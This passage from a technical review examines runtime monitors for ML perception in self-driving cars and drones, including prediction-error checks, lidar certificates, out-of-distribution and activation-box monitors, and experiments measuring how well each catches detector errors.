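where *P* is the variance of the prediction (its typical error, squared) and *R* is the variance of the sensor. Suppose the model places the vehicle ahead at 20 metres, with a typical error of 0.3 metres, and the radar has a typical error of 0.4. Then *K* is 0.09 / 0.25, or 0.36. A reading of 20.5 metres would move the estimate to 20.18. Differences of about half a metre (√0.25) are normal in this case, so the reading is unremarkable. A reading of 26 metres would differ by 12 times the normal amount, and either the sensor or the model must be wrong.

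The same comparison can identify an object. If a detected object could be either a bicycle or a pedestrian, the software can keep both possibilities and predict a different movement for each. Bicycles generally travel with the traffic and pedestrians cross it, so within a few frames one prediction should match the object's movement better.

Jha and colleagues use the death of a pedestrian struck by an Uber self-driving car in Arizona in March 2018 to show the danger of a model with too little memory. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and classified her as a vehicle. Its lidar then switched between labelling her a vehicle, a bicycle, "other" and unknown. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it never established where she was going. A predictive system would have kept the object in its model and treated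 each change of label as an error to explain.

When a surprise occurs, the software can adjust how it uses the sensors, revise the model, or change the car's situation. A second layer, which has general knowledge such as the rules of the road, chooses among these responses. If the sun dazzles the cameras, for instance, their data will stop matching the model while the radar data still matches. Persistent errors from the cameras alone suggest that they are at fault and that the world has not changed. The software could ignore the cameras for a while or move the car into the shade of a nearby truck. If fog hides the lane markings from the cameras, the software could infer the lanes from the movement of neighbouring cars, which radar and proximity sensors can still track.

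In both examples the car keeps driving, whereas an environmental channel would switch to the backup. That is an advantage, but both solutions need other working sensors and a truck or other traffic in the right place. On an empty road in fog, the car has no neighbouring traffic from which to infer the lanes.

The second layer also needs its own assurance. Jha and colleagues argue that its reasoning mostly makes the model more cautious, as when it adds a possible hidden vehicle behind a truck. But in another of their examples, the camera detects a bicycle painted on the back of a van, and the second layer infers that the object must be a van because bicycles are not allowed on the freeway. The same rule could remove a real cyclist from the model if one strayed onto the road.

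### A system blind to red cars

The design relies on small prediction errors being good evidence that the model is right. Jha and colleagues themselves describe the worst case, in which the perception software cannot detect red cars. The sensors report no red cars, so the model contains none and predicts that the sensors will report none. The next readings confirm the prediction, so there is no surprise until the collision.

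A detector that misses people in the dark can fail in the same way. If a pedestrian is standing at an unlit kerb and the detector has never found her, she is not in the model. The model predicts no pedestrian and the camera's software finds none, so the prediction error is zero. If the detector had found her earlier under a street lamp, her disappearance would have produced an error. Prediction error is thus good at revealing sudden changes in what the sensors report, but it cannot reveal something the camera has missed from the start unless another kind of sensor detects it.

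Jha and colleagues call such faults systemic when they affect a significant part of the possible inputs for a significant time, and they require developers to remove these faults before the system goes into use. To look for them, they propose that engineers simulate an artificial world, feed the corresponding images and readings to the perception software, and compare the model it builds with the artificial world. They think a few million simulated miles, some with rain and fog added, could provide reasonable assurance. This is far less than the hundreds of millions to tens of billions of miles they cite for demonstrating safety by test driving, because the simulation is meant to find widespread faults, not rare ones.

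The result would be only as reliable as the simulated images. For example, a simulator that darkened images to imitate dusk without adding sensor noise could miss much of the damage that low light does. Finding no problems in daylight would also be no evidence that the system works in the dark. An independent monitor that checks the light could at least confirm that the car is still in the lighting conditions the tests covered, so the two designs can work together.

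Rushby (2021), in *Model-Centered Assurance for Safe Autonomy*, suggests another defence, in which a separate computer would build a second world model by deliberately different methods and the system would compare the two or exchange them from time to time. This could reveal what only one of the models misses. However, it requires a second perception system, and the 2020 paper had given the expense of such a system and doubts about its quality as reasons for sharing one.

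### Experiments on the model-centred design

The 2020 paper is conceptual and contains no mathematics or case study. The slides of a follow-up talk, *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* (Jha, Rushby and Shankar, 2022), still listed experimental validation as a need, with a note that Jha and others now had some results.

In *Runtime Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks Using Top-Down Context Models*, Roy, Cobb, Jha and colleagues built a two-layer monitor inspired by the earlier paper. The first layer measures how far a network's internal features, and the features that most influenced its decision, are from those seen in training. The second predicts what an object should be from the other objects in the picture, so it treats an elephant in an unlikely setting as surprising.

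They tested the first layer on standard collections of small images, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar ones. In one test, it caught 84% of the unfamiliar images, against 73% for the best of three earlier methods. In another, it caught 98%, slightly fewer than the best earlier method. For the second layer, they made 106,060 pictures with objects pasted into surprising contexts. The monitor scored an AUC of 0.980, meaning it would rank a random out-of-place object as more surprising than a random ordinary one 98% of the time. Using the network's own low confidence as the warning sign scored only 0.043, where guessing would score 0.5. Reversing that rule to flag high confidence would have scored 0.957, so the second layer's advantage is smaller than it first appears.

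These experiments used still images and tested whether a monitor can recognise unfamiliar or out-of-place objects. They did not test whether a system could predict its next sensor readings while driving, or how cameras performed in fog or low sun. The results therefore give little support to the central claim that prediction error can reveal a faulty world model in time to act.

Roy and colleagues also describe, but did not test, a way for a proximity sensor to check a model built from camera images. The software would calculate what the sensor should detect and compare that with the actual reading. They call this comparison a "falsifiable test" of the model. If the sensor responds to solid objects whatever their colour, the test could break the loop in the red-car example.

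Rushby remains doubtful about learned perception in his later work. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) set out a "dependability perspective", under which engineers cannot assure the accuracy of a world model built by machine learning. In a position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025), they urge engineers to focus more on using AI safely within a larger system and less on making the AI itself safe.

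### Making the main system prove its case

Jackson and colleagues also let the monitor use the main system's sensors, but the trusted part of their design does not rely on the main system's interpretation of the readings. With each proposed action, the main system must submit a certificate containing sensor readings that show the action is safe. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the main system can choose which ones to include but cannot alter them. The monitor then checks the certificate, and this check can be simple even though finding good evidence may take complex software.

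In Jackson and colleagues' main example, a car submits a set of lidar points as a certificate for continuing straight ahead. The monitor checks that every point lies beyond the stopping distance, that the points span the whole lane, and that the gaps between neighbouring points are small enough. Any nearer obstacle wider and taller than the permitted gaps would have blocked at least one laser pulse, so the lane must be clear of such obstacles. The monitor has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the software that filters out snow and prepares the certificate. Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the monitor's code meets its specification.

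They tested the design without the cryptographic signatures on a one-tenth-scale model car, using confetti as snow. The monitor accepted certificates for a clear path despite the confetti. When they altered the main software so that it wrongly discarded thin obstacles (plastic cables representing fallen branches), the monitor rejected the certificate because the missing points left gaps in the evidence.

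A camera-based detector gives no sign that it has missed someone. If lidar software discards an obstacle, however, the missing data leaves a hole that makes the car stop. Lidar also supplies its own light, so its evidence is no weaker in the dark.

It is harder to see how a camera could certify that a road is empty, because a picture does not directly measure distance. Jackson and colleagues' camera certificate covers only lane markings. The monitor checks that the proposed lane lines are parallel, correctly spaced and consistent with bright edges in the image. On recorded drives, including one on a rainy night, it caught several errors by the driver-assistance system openpilot, which corrected them all within a few seconds.

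The lidar certificate cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, and it can miss a tall, very thin object that passes through its gaps. A fault in the main software can also prevent it from producing a valid certificate, so the car may stop on a clear road, even where stopping is dangerous. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could give the monitor its own additional sensor and use the main system only to select the area to check.

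## The case for monitoring the image and the network instead

A sensor such as a light meter covers only the conditions that engineers thought to measure, and an integrated monitor is limited by the accuracy of its model of the world. Some engineers therefore prefer to monitor the camera image or the network. An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor rejects images unlike the training data. A model-scope monitor checks the network's internal values or outputs for signs of error. Both are software only, so the vehicle carries no extra sensor.

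Because these monitors work on what the network receives or computes, they can respond to problems that nobody listed in advance, as long as those problems measurably change the image. Suppose condensation forms on a drone's lens on a bright morning. A light meter still reads tens of thousands of lux, but the picture loses its sharp edges, and software that measures edge sharpness can reject it. The same check would respond to a lens knocked out of focus.

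The image also reflects the camera's settings, which a light meter does not measure. *Active Control of Camera Parameters for Object Detection Algorithms* (2017) tested four detection algorithms at 50, 400 and 3,200 lux with various shutter speeds and gains. Performance generally rose with the light, peaked and then fell. It also depended on the settings, and some algorithms were more sensitive to them than others. *A Possible Reason for why Data-Driven Beats Theory-Driven Computer Vision* (2019) reported that results for one combination of light and settings did not carry over easily to another. A lux limit is therefore reliable only for the exposure settings that engineers tested.

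Some errors, such as mistaking a roadside post for a pedestrian at noon, are unrelated to outside conditions. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) rates extra sensors such as lidar as very powerful for exposing inconsistent predictions, but concludes that simple sensor signals cannot adequately monitor purely semantic tasks such as classification.

### Limits learned from the training images

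An OOD monitor can be quite simple. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the German Aerospace Center that reduces each image to four numbers between 0 and 1. The researchers chose the four measures after interviewing specialists in machine perception.

Brightness is the average grey level of the pixels, divided by the maximum of 255. Saturation is the average strength of the colours, which haze tends to reduce. Entropy measures how widely the grey levels are spread, and serves as a stand-in for contrast:

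*H* = −Σ *p*(*i*) log₂ *p*(*i*)

Here *p*(*i*) is the share of pixels with grey level *i*. If all 256 levels are equally common, *H* is 8 bits, and the monitor divides by 8 to give a score of 1. If fog reduces the picture to 32 equally common greys, *H* is 5 bits and the score drops to about 0.63. For the edge amount, the software applies a Laplace filter, which compares each pixel with its neighbours, and calculates the share of pixels where the result is at least 25 on the 255-point scale.

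To set the monitor's limits, the developers compute the four numbers for every training image and fit a smooth curve, called a beta distribution, to each set of values. They then place the limits where training images become rare. For example, if only 1% of the training images have a brightness below 0.22, the lower limit for brightness is 0.22. The monitor can reject an image if any one of the four numbers is outside its limits. With 1% cut off at each end of all four ranges, it would reject up to 8% of ordinary images.

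Separate limits can miss unusual combinations of values. Suppose that brighter training images usually have more edges, with a correlation of 0.8, and that a new image is 1.5 standard deviations above average in brightness and 1.5 below average in edges. The combination is unusual, even though neither value is unusual alone. Torens and colleagues therefore also use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image is from the average while allowing for such correlations. This image would have a distance of 4.7, compared with only 1.6 for an image 1.5 standard deviations above average in both.

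Setting the limits requires no examples of failure or knowledge of how the network works, but the limits therefore contain no information about how well the network performs. A 1% cut-off marks where training images become rare, and the network may still work far beyond that point or fail well before it.

Automatic exposure can keep the measured brightness of the image steady at dusk, though other image measurements may still change. For example, the edge filter can register grain from high gain as extra edges. Engineers would have to test whether these changes cross the monitor's limits before the detector starts to miss people.

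### Boxes around the network's internal values

A neural network passes an image through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers. In the last few layers, these lists tend to be similar for objects of the same class. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) use this similarity to monitor a classifier, which assigns each image to one of a fixed set of classes. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs has to label a frog as one or the other, and the monitor is meant to reject that label.

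To build the monitor, developers run the training images through the finished network and record the numbers at one late layer for each image the network classifies correctly. For each class, they note the lowest and highest value at each position in that layer. These ranges form a box. In operation, the monitor looks up the box for the class the network has chosen and accepts the answer only if every number falls within its range.

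Henzinger and colleagues illustrate the method with a layer of two numbers. Four training images of one class give (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48), so the box runs from 0.30 to 0.52 for the first number and from 0.45 to 0.51 for the second. The monitor accepts the network's answer if a new image gives (0.45, 0.50), which is inside the box, and rejects it if the image gives (0.20, 0.40), which is outside.

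The check takes only two comparisons per number and leaves the network unchanged. Its weakness is that the box includes empty space. An image that gives (0.31, 0.51) would pass, although it falls in a corner with no training images nearby, and a layer with hundreds of numbers has far more such corners. Henzinger and colleagues reduce the problem by sorting each class into clusters and drawing a smaller box around each cluster. Smaller boxes let fewer errors through but reject more correct answers, so developers can enlarge them if false alarms become too frequent.

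Detectors need an adapted version, which checks one list of numbers for each object the detector reports. This leaves a serious gap, because the monitor has no list to check for a pedestrian the detector misses.

Other model-scope monitors are designed to close this gap. Rahman and colleagues describe one that looks for possible missed objects in the detector's feature maps, the grids of internal values it computes before drawing boxes. Lerch (2026) compares a detector's internal features with those of a visual foundation model, a large network trained for general image understanding. If the two disagree strongly, the monitor warns that the detector may have missed someone. This approach addresses silent misses directly, but it adds a second large network, which is much harder to verify than a set of ranges.

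*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a different monitor for an aircraft's runway-finding network. This monitor would discard an output if the network's internal values lacked the meaningful features its final stage normally relies on, even if the image looked ordinary and the output seemed confident.

### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

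OOD monitoring relies on the idea that networks work on familiar images and fail on unfamiliar ones. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that unfamiliar inputs and the inputs a network gets wrong overlap only partly.

In one experiment, small photographs of animals and vehicles were progressively brightened. As the brightness factor rose from 1 to 2, 3 and 4, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and 38%. There is no obvious point at which the pictures become "unfamiliar". A monitor that rejected everything at factor 2 would discard four correct answers for every wrong one. The classifier recognised one cat even at the highest brightness but misclassified a frog in an unaltered picture.

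Guérin and colleagues then tested how much a perfect OOD monitor would help. They mixed ordinary test images with images that were altered, deliberately misleading or from new classes, in 27 combinations and with two network designs. Since they knew which images were which, they could simulate a monitor that rejected every unfamiliar image and accepted every familiar one. This monitor typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors even with new classes, which should be the easiest case because the network cannot classify them correctly. All of the missed errors were on familiar images. With altered and misleading images, the monitor missed a larger share of errors and also rejected many correct answers.

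The experiments used small pictures with one object each, so the figures don't apply directly to pedestrian detection. The distinction does apply, and it applies equally to an environmental channel, because dark scenes and scenes that produce wrong outputs are also different sets.

Developers should therefore judge a monitor by the errors it catches, not by how well it recognises unfamiliar images. Guérin and colleagues found that the two tests ranked six existing monitors differently. They also improved box monitors slightly by building the boxes without the training images that the classifier got wrong (127 of 50,000 for one classifier), because such outliers can stretch a box. This raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no increase in false alarms.

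### Three measures of a monitor

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes three measures for comparing monitors of any kind. In their simplest form, each network output is either right or wrong, and the monitor either accepts or rejects it. Safety gain is the share of all outputs that are wrong and rejected. Residual hazard is the share that are wrong and accepted, and availability cost is the share that are right and rejected. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the network's original error rate.

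The original definitions are more general. They compare the whole system's safety with and without the monitor, so the safety gain can be negative if needless interventions cause more danger than the monitor prevents. The simple form counts every rejected error as a gain, which assumes that the backup function is always safe.

### Three monitors for a runway detector

Dario and colleagues used the simple form to compare three monitors on the same task, finding the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They used synthetic images from the LARD dataset, generated with Google Earth Studio. The stated ODD required clear daylight, good weather and a fully visible runway. It also required the aircraft to be inside a "landing cone" 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a descent angle between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees, with limits on sideways position, roll, pitch and yaw.

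Only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images, about 64%, lay inside the cone, so the training domain and the ODD differed considerably even in a dataset made for this purpose. Dario and colleagues removed the images outside the cone and used the rest to train and validate YOLOv5-n, a small, fast detector.

The three monitors worked in series. The ODD monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were inside the cone. The OOD monitor checked brightness, saturation, entropy and edge amount, as in the German design. The model-scope monitor drew boxes around the detector's last-layer values, using only correct detections to set the boxes, following Guérin and colleagues.

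The main test used 2,212 artificial images of 79 runways that were not in the detector's training data. Dario and colleagues counted an image as an error if the detector missed the runway, reported a false one, or drew a box that didn't match the runway closely enough. Even a box of exactly the right size would fail if it was about 18% of its width too far to one side.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate among accepted images |
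|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
| Model-scope | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
| ODD + OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 19.5% |
| ODD + model-scope | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 17.6% |
| OOD + model-scope | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 18.0% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |

*Results on the uncorrupted runway images. The last column is calculated from the others.*

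Without a monitor, 20.2% of the images produced errors. All three monitors together caught nearly half of these, and Dario and colleagues take the rising safety gain as evidence that the monitors complement each other. But the combination rejected about 41% of all images, including 31.1% of all images that were rejected even though the detector had handled them correctly. Rejecting the same number at random would have produced a safety gain of 0.082, not far below the monitors' 0.097.

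The last column shows that when the system did use the detector's output, that output was wrong 17.7% of the time, compared with 20.2% without any monitor. Most of the safety gain came from using the detector less often rather than from picking out its errors.

The model-scope monitor was the most selective: about 38% of the images it rejected were errors, compared with 22% for the ODD monitor, 21% for the OOD monitor and 20% for random rejection. This supports the case for looking inside the network. The ODD monitor's poor result suggests that the detector worked almost as well outside the landing cone as inside it, even though it had no training images from outside.

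The ODD monitor could check only the simulated position and attitude. The ODD also required daylight and good weather, but the dataset had no light or weather readings. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a light or visibility sensor would have done better or worse.

### What happened when the images got worse

Dario and colleagues then corrupted the test images with brightness changes, two kinds of blur, artificial fog and random noise, each at three levels of severity. They left out the ODD monitor because the corruptions did not change the aircraft's recorded position or attitude. The table gives five of the 15 results. "Caught" is the safety gain and "wrongly rejected" is the availability cost, both as percentages of all images.

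| Corruption | Errors without a monitor | OOD: caught | OOD: wrongly rejected | Model-scope: caught | Model-scope: wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24.2% | 8.9% | 31.1% | 5.0% | 7.6% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 28.1% | 66.6% | 8.0% | 9.0% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 6.0% | 13.4% | 6.2% | 10.8% |
| Heavy brightness change | 60.5% | 60.5% | 39.5% | 20.4% | 9.8% |
| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 4.7% | 8.5% |

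*Selected results on corrupted runway images.*

The OOD monitor rejected every image under heavy noise and heavy brightness changes, so it caught every error. Rejecting everything is sensible when most outputs are wrong, and an environmental channel would do much the same.

The same approach was wasteful in heavy fog, where the OOD monitor rejected 95% of the images, most of which the detector had got right. In light fog, the monitor did worse than chance, as the detector was wrong on 22% of the rejected images and just over 25% of the accepted ones. The monitor was responding to the fog, as intended, but the fog was a poor guide to which images would cause errors. Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for such images because they are rare in practice, though how rare they are depends on where the aircraft flies.

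Frosted blur of medium severity nearly doubled the detector's error rate, but most of the blurred images stayed within all four statistical limits, so the limits missed them.

The model-scope monitor, which had been the most selective on clean images, caught less than 6% of the errors under heavy noise. Dario and colleagues explain that such monitors depend on the network whose output they check, so whatever disturbs the network can also disturb the monitor. The low rate may also be due to missed runways, which leave the box method with nothing to check. Dario and colleagues recommend using an OOD monitor first to remove clearly abnormal images, and then a model-scope monitor for the rest.

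None of these tests reproduced dusk, because the standard brightness corruption makes images lighter and the noise was added to otherwise normal images. Dario and colleagues conclude that the availability of the individual monitors is still too low for safety-critical use.

### Flight tests at the German Aerospace Center

Torens and colleagues tested a combined ODD and OOD monitor on a real aircraft. Their system is meant for an air taxi that must not land if anyone is on the landing pad. A small detector, YOLOv7-tiny, looks for people in images from a downward-facing camera. The ODD monitor uses satellite positioning, motion sensors and a terrain map to check that the aircraft is in the permitted area, 20 to 50 metres above the ground, flying at no more than 10 metres a second, with its camera tilted no more than 10 degrees. The OOD monitor checks the four image statistics. A safety switch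 treats the detector's output as trustworthy only if both monitors' checks pass.

In October 2022, the team flew a six-rotor drone over mannequins at an airfield in Cochstedt. They made 12 flights, recorded 6,993 images and labelled a random sample of 587. Several flights deliberately went outside the operational design domain (ODD), for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. Across the whole sample, the detector found 51% of the mannequins, and 74% of its detections were correct. Within the ODD, it found 87%, and 96% of its detections were correct.

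This is a much larger improvement than the runway experiment showed. Torens and colleagues chose height, speed and angle because they affect how large and sharp a person appears, and some of their flights went far beyond the limits. An ODD monitor can therefore work well when it measures something that strongly affects the network. However, they did not report how many correct detections the monitor would have rejected, so its effect on availability is unknown.

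On the last flight, three layers of transparent tape covered the lens to imitate a camera fault. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the edge amount never rose above 0.01, whereas it never fell below 0.1 in the comparison flights. A single threshold between these values would have separated all the taped images from the others. Neither a light meter nor any of the ODD monitor's sensors would have detected this fault. However, the test covered only one fault, a severe one, and the comparison did not measure how many people the detector missed through the tape.

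The tests also did not address low light. The aircraft's operating conditions included "daylight conditions" and "good weather", but no sensor checked for either, and the team flew only in good daylight. The published system was not yet connected to the autopilot. It displayed its warnings on a video feed, and the human pilot was the fallback.

### A product for fixed cameras

Similar checks are available commercially. NVIDIA's *Safety AI Monitor (SAIM)* checks cameras mounted around a workplace. NVIDIA uses these cameras to show robots what their own sensors cannot detect, such as a worker behind a wall. During installation, the software measures each camera's normal brightness, contrast, sharpness, detail and colour over a set period. It then scores new frames against these measurements and reports the camera as invalid if the score stays too low. It can flag a blocked lens, condensation,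 lost focus or a lighting fault.

The software sensibly treats every camera as untrusted at start-up until a run of frames has passed the checks, and ignores brief glitches so that its verdict doesn't keep changing. The product description gives no figures for missed faults or false alarms.

A fixed camera makes the task much easier because its background rarely changes. Even so, NVIDIA tells users to repeat the learning stage whenever the camera's mounting or scene changes, and a car's scene changes constantly. A monitor that learns only from daytime images may reject ordinary night images, but one that also learns from night images treats darkness as normal, even if the detector performs badly in it.

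### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have recorded a light or visibility sensor and a camera together, then compared whether the sensor's readings or the image statistics better predict the same detector's errors.

The nearest study is *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues, 2023), which used a test hall with artificial rain and fog. The researchers drove a white car towards a camera from 20 metres away in dry air, light rain, heavy rain, and fog with a visibility of about eight metres, with the hall lit and then completely dark. They recorded the confidence of a YOLOv5 detector and measured the sharpness, brightness and contrast of the images. They knew the weather from the hall's settings, so they did not need a separate sensor as an alternative predictor.

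By day, fog harmed detection far more than rain did, and the detector's scores approached their normal level only when the car was close. Yet the foggy daytime images were the brightest and had the highest contrast, so a monitor that rejected only dark or low-contrast images would have passed them. Sharpness was a better clue, since fog produced the blurriest daytime images. A forward-scatter meter would have read far outside its clear-air range in fog that thick.

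The contrast result also depended on the setting. *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019) used another fog chamber and found that fog reduced the contrast of a standard camera's images, as the usual model of scattering predicts. Entropy is also an imperfect substitute for a visibility reading. *Expressway visibility estimation based on image entropy* (2018) found that the entropy of fog and haze images did not follow measured visibility in detail.

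In Sezgin and colleagues' hall, the detector often missed the car altogether at night, when the only light came from the car itself, even though nearly half of the detector's training images showed night scenes. An OOD monitor trained on the same images might well have classified these pictures as familiar.

Sezgin and colleagues avoided this problem in their monitor. They combined sharpness, brightness and contrast in a set of readable rules, and tuned them to match the detector's confidence and the accuracy of its boxes. The monitor therefore estimates how well the detector can work with the image, rather than how ordinary the image looks. But they developed it with one white car in one hall, so the rules would need new data before anyone could rely on them on a public road.

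## Whether measured conditions predict when the network fails

An environmental sensor helps only if its measurements predict the network's errors. A condition can raise the error rate without predicting most individual errors. The drone and driving experiments showed that detectors miss more people in low light, but not that a light reading predicts which people they will miss.

### Error rates and individual errors

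Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, trained a YOLOv12 detector on BDD100K, a large collection of driving images labelled with the weather and time of day. On the validation images, the detector found 65% of people in clear daytime scenes, 58% on rainy nights and 23% in fog at dawn or dusk. The fog figure comes from only 22 people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 44%.

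The detector did worse in rain at night and probably much worse in fog at dawn or dusk. But only 174 of its 8,549 misses occurred in these two conditions, while 1,484 occurred in clear daytime scenes. A monitor that rejected the detector's output in both conditions would have caught 2% of the misses and discarded 223 correct detections.

A monitor that knows only the conditions must treat every image taken in them alike. Its success therefore depends on the share of encounters that happen in the rejected condition, *q*, the miss rate there, *b*, and the miss rate elsewhere, *g*:

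share of misses caught = *qb* / (*qb* + (1 − *q*)*g*)

The table applies this formula to the BDD100K results and to two experiments described earlier. For those two, it assumes that half of all encounters happen in the dark.

| Rejected condition | Share of encounters | Miss rate there | Miss rate elsewhere | Share of misses caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog at dawn or dusk, BDD100K | 0.1% | 77% | 35% | 0.2% |
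| Rainy night, BDD100K | 1.5% | 42% | 35% | 1.8% |
| City streets at night, EuroCity Persons | 50% | 20% | 14% | 59% |
| Drone images at 13% of their original light | 50% | 99% | 11% | 90% |

*What a monitor could catch from the condition alone. The last column is calculated.*

On the city streets, rejecting half of the encounters at random would catch 50% of the misses, so the night rule catches only nine percentage points more than chance. Four out of five of its rejections are unnecessary, whereas almost every rejection in the drone experiment is justified. A light reading can thus predict individual errors when the network fails almost completely, but it predicts them poorly when the network performs only somewhat worse.

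### A direct test on driving images

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, tested whether conditions could predict a detector's misses. They ran YOLOv5x6, a publicly available detector, on BDD100K images and recorded whether it missed an object in each one. They also recorded eight conditions per image. Three were labels for the weather, the scene (such as city street or highway) and the time of day. The other five were scores for brightness, contrast and clearness, and yes-or-no flags for blur and low contrast, all taken from the image itself. After they removed images with undefined labels, 6,127 images remained for training the monitors and 2,626 for testing them.

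Their own monitor sorts images into groups with similar conditions. It takes the training images one at a time, adds each to a group it resembles or starts a new group, and merges or drops groups as it goes. Each group has a prototype, which is the average of its members. An image's degree of membership falls with its distance *d* from the prototype:

*μ* = 1 / (1 + *d*²/*σ*²)

Here *σ* is the group's typical spread. An image that matches the prototype exactly has a membership of 1, and one at a distance of *σ* has 0.5. The method is called fuzzy because membership is a matter of degree. A readable rule then links each group to a prediction of whether the detector will be reliable.

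The training produced ten groups, and the rules marked two as unreliable. Both centred on city streets, one on clear nights with a brightness score of 18 and the other on overcast days with a score of 111. A light meter could have warned of the night-time group but probably not of the daytime one.

Salvi and colleagues excluded both groups from the ODD. The remaining ODD covered clear, partly cloudy, overcast and snowy weather, on city streets and highways, at any time of day, and it contained 87% of the test images. For a safety argument about a stopped car ahead, they then added up the miss rates of the eight "reliable" groups, weighted by how often each group occurred and with a margin for sampling error. The result was 0.23, meaning that the detector might still fail in nearly a quarter of frames even after the unreliable conditions were excluded.

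They next tested whether a monitor could find the remaining misses. All the monitors except the random one used the same eight conditions.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Share of rejected images with a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.202 | 0.194 | 0.236 | 46% |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 0.185 | 0.290 | 0.208 | 47% |
| Decision tree | 0.193 | 0.221 | 0.206 | 48% |
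| Neural network | 0.033 | 0.442 | 0.050 | 40% |
| Fuzzy monitor | 0.018 | 0.397 | 0.014 | 55% |

*Results within the reduced ODD. The last column is calculated from the others.*

The naive Bayes monitor and the decision tree, two simple standard classifiers, each rejected about 40% of the images and did no better than random rejection. The fuzzy monitor was somewhat more selective, but it rejected only 3% of the images and caught about 4% of the misses.

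Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor, but the totals range from 0.40 to 0.47, so small differences between the rows mean little. The totals are also well above the 0.23 in the safety argument, perhaps because the two calculations count different misses.

Salvi and colleagues also counted only the misses that could cause a collision with a stopped car. These occurred in roughly a dozen images, about half a percent of the total. The fuzzy monitor caught none of them. The neural network caught about 85%, but only by needlessly rejecting 77% of all images.

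They attribute the fuzzy monitor's low safety gain to the operational design domain, which had already excluded the conditions where the detector was unreliable. This reasonably explains why there were only a dozen dangerous misses. It doesn't explain the main result, because the detector still missed something in at least 40% of the images, which left many misses for the monitor to catch.

### What the test implies for a light meter

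None of the inputs came from a separate sensor. People had assigned the labels, and "night" covers both a bright shopping street and an unlit lane. The brightness score was more precise, but it measured the image after the camera's exposure control had adjusted it. A lux reading might have separated the night images better, but it would not have helped with occlusion, such as a car hidden behind a van at noon.

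The test also covered only images inside the ODD, whereas an environmental channel is mainly meant to detect when a vehicle leaves it. The tables do not include miss rates for the two excluded groups, so how much the exclusion improved safety cannot be determined from them. The experiment is good evidence that coarse information about the environment cannot identify the errors that remain in moderate conditions, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens when light drops sharply.

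A monitor that cannot identify individual errors may still prevent the ones that matter most. Salvi and colleagues assume a tracker, software that keeps a record of objects between frames and drops a car only after nine consecutive misses. If each frame had an independent 23% chance of a miss, all nine frames would be missed in about two of every million nine-frame sequences. With a 90% chance, this would happen in 39% of sequences. Real misses are not independent, since a detector that misses a car in one frame is likely to miss it in the next. Still, a condition that raises the miss rate to 90% is far more dangerous than scattered misses, so detecting that condition may be enough.

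### Learned predictors of failure

Another approach is to train a second network to predict how well the first will perform. Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, did this for a classifier that reads speed-limit signs. They applied all 25 combinations of five haze levels and five blur levels to 4,110 images, producing 102,750 images. The classifier was 98% accurate on the original images. Its accuracy was at least 70% in 15 combinations, between 40% and 70% in seven, and below 40% in three. These three bands corresponded to normal driving, a reduced top speed, and stopping or handing over to a human.

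The monitor, a small neural network, learned to assign each picture to one of the bands and was right 92% of the time, compared with 60% for always choosing the top band. It did not predict whether the classifier would misread a particular sign. Even when the monitor correctly chose the top band, up to 30% of the classifier's answers could be wrong.

The 92% is also likely to overstate the monitor's performance. Vardal and colleagues shuffled the degraded pictures before splitting them into training and test sets, so versions of the same sign probably appeared in both. They also applied the haze and blur evenly across each picture, whereas real fog obscures distant objects more than near ones. They plan to test more realistic degradation.

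*Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) describes a more detailed forecast, which uses one image to estimate how a particular detector would perform in the current condition at every confidence threshold. The system could then adjust the threshold as conditions change. The estimate still describes the detector's behaviour in the condition as a whole.

Other predictors try to assess each frame. *LFA* (2026) sorts them by the evidence they use. Some rely on the detector's confidence, some use an extra network to predict a score such as mAP for the frame, and others look for disagreement between sensors. *LFA* itself describes a model-scope monitor, which reads internal features. These features can differ between two frames taken in the same light, so in principle they can separate good outputs from bad ones where a light meter cannot.

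### Finding the cause

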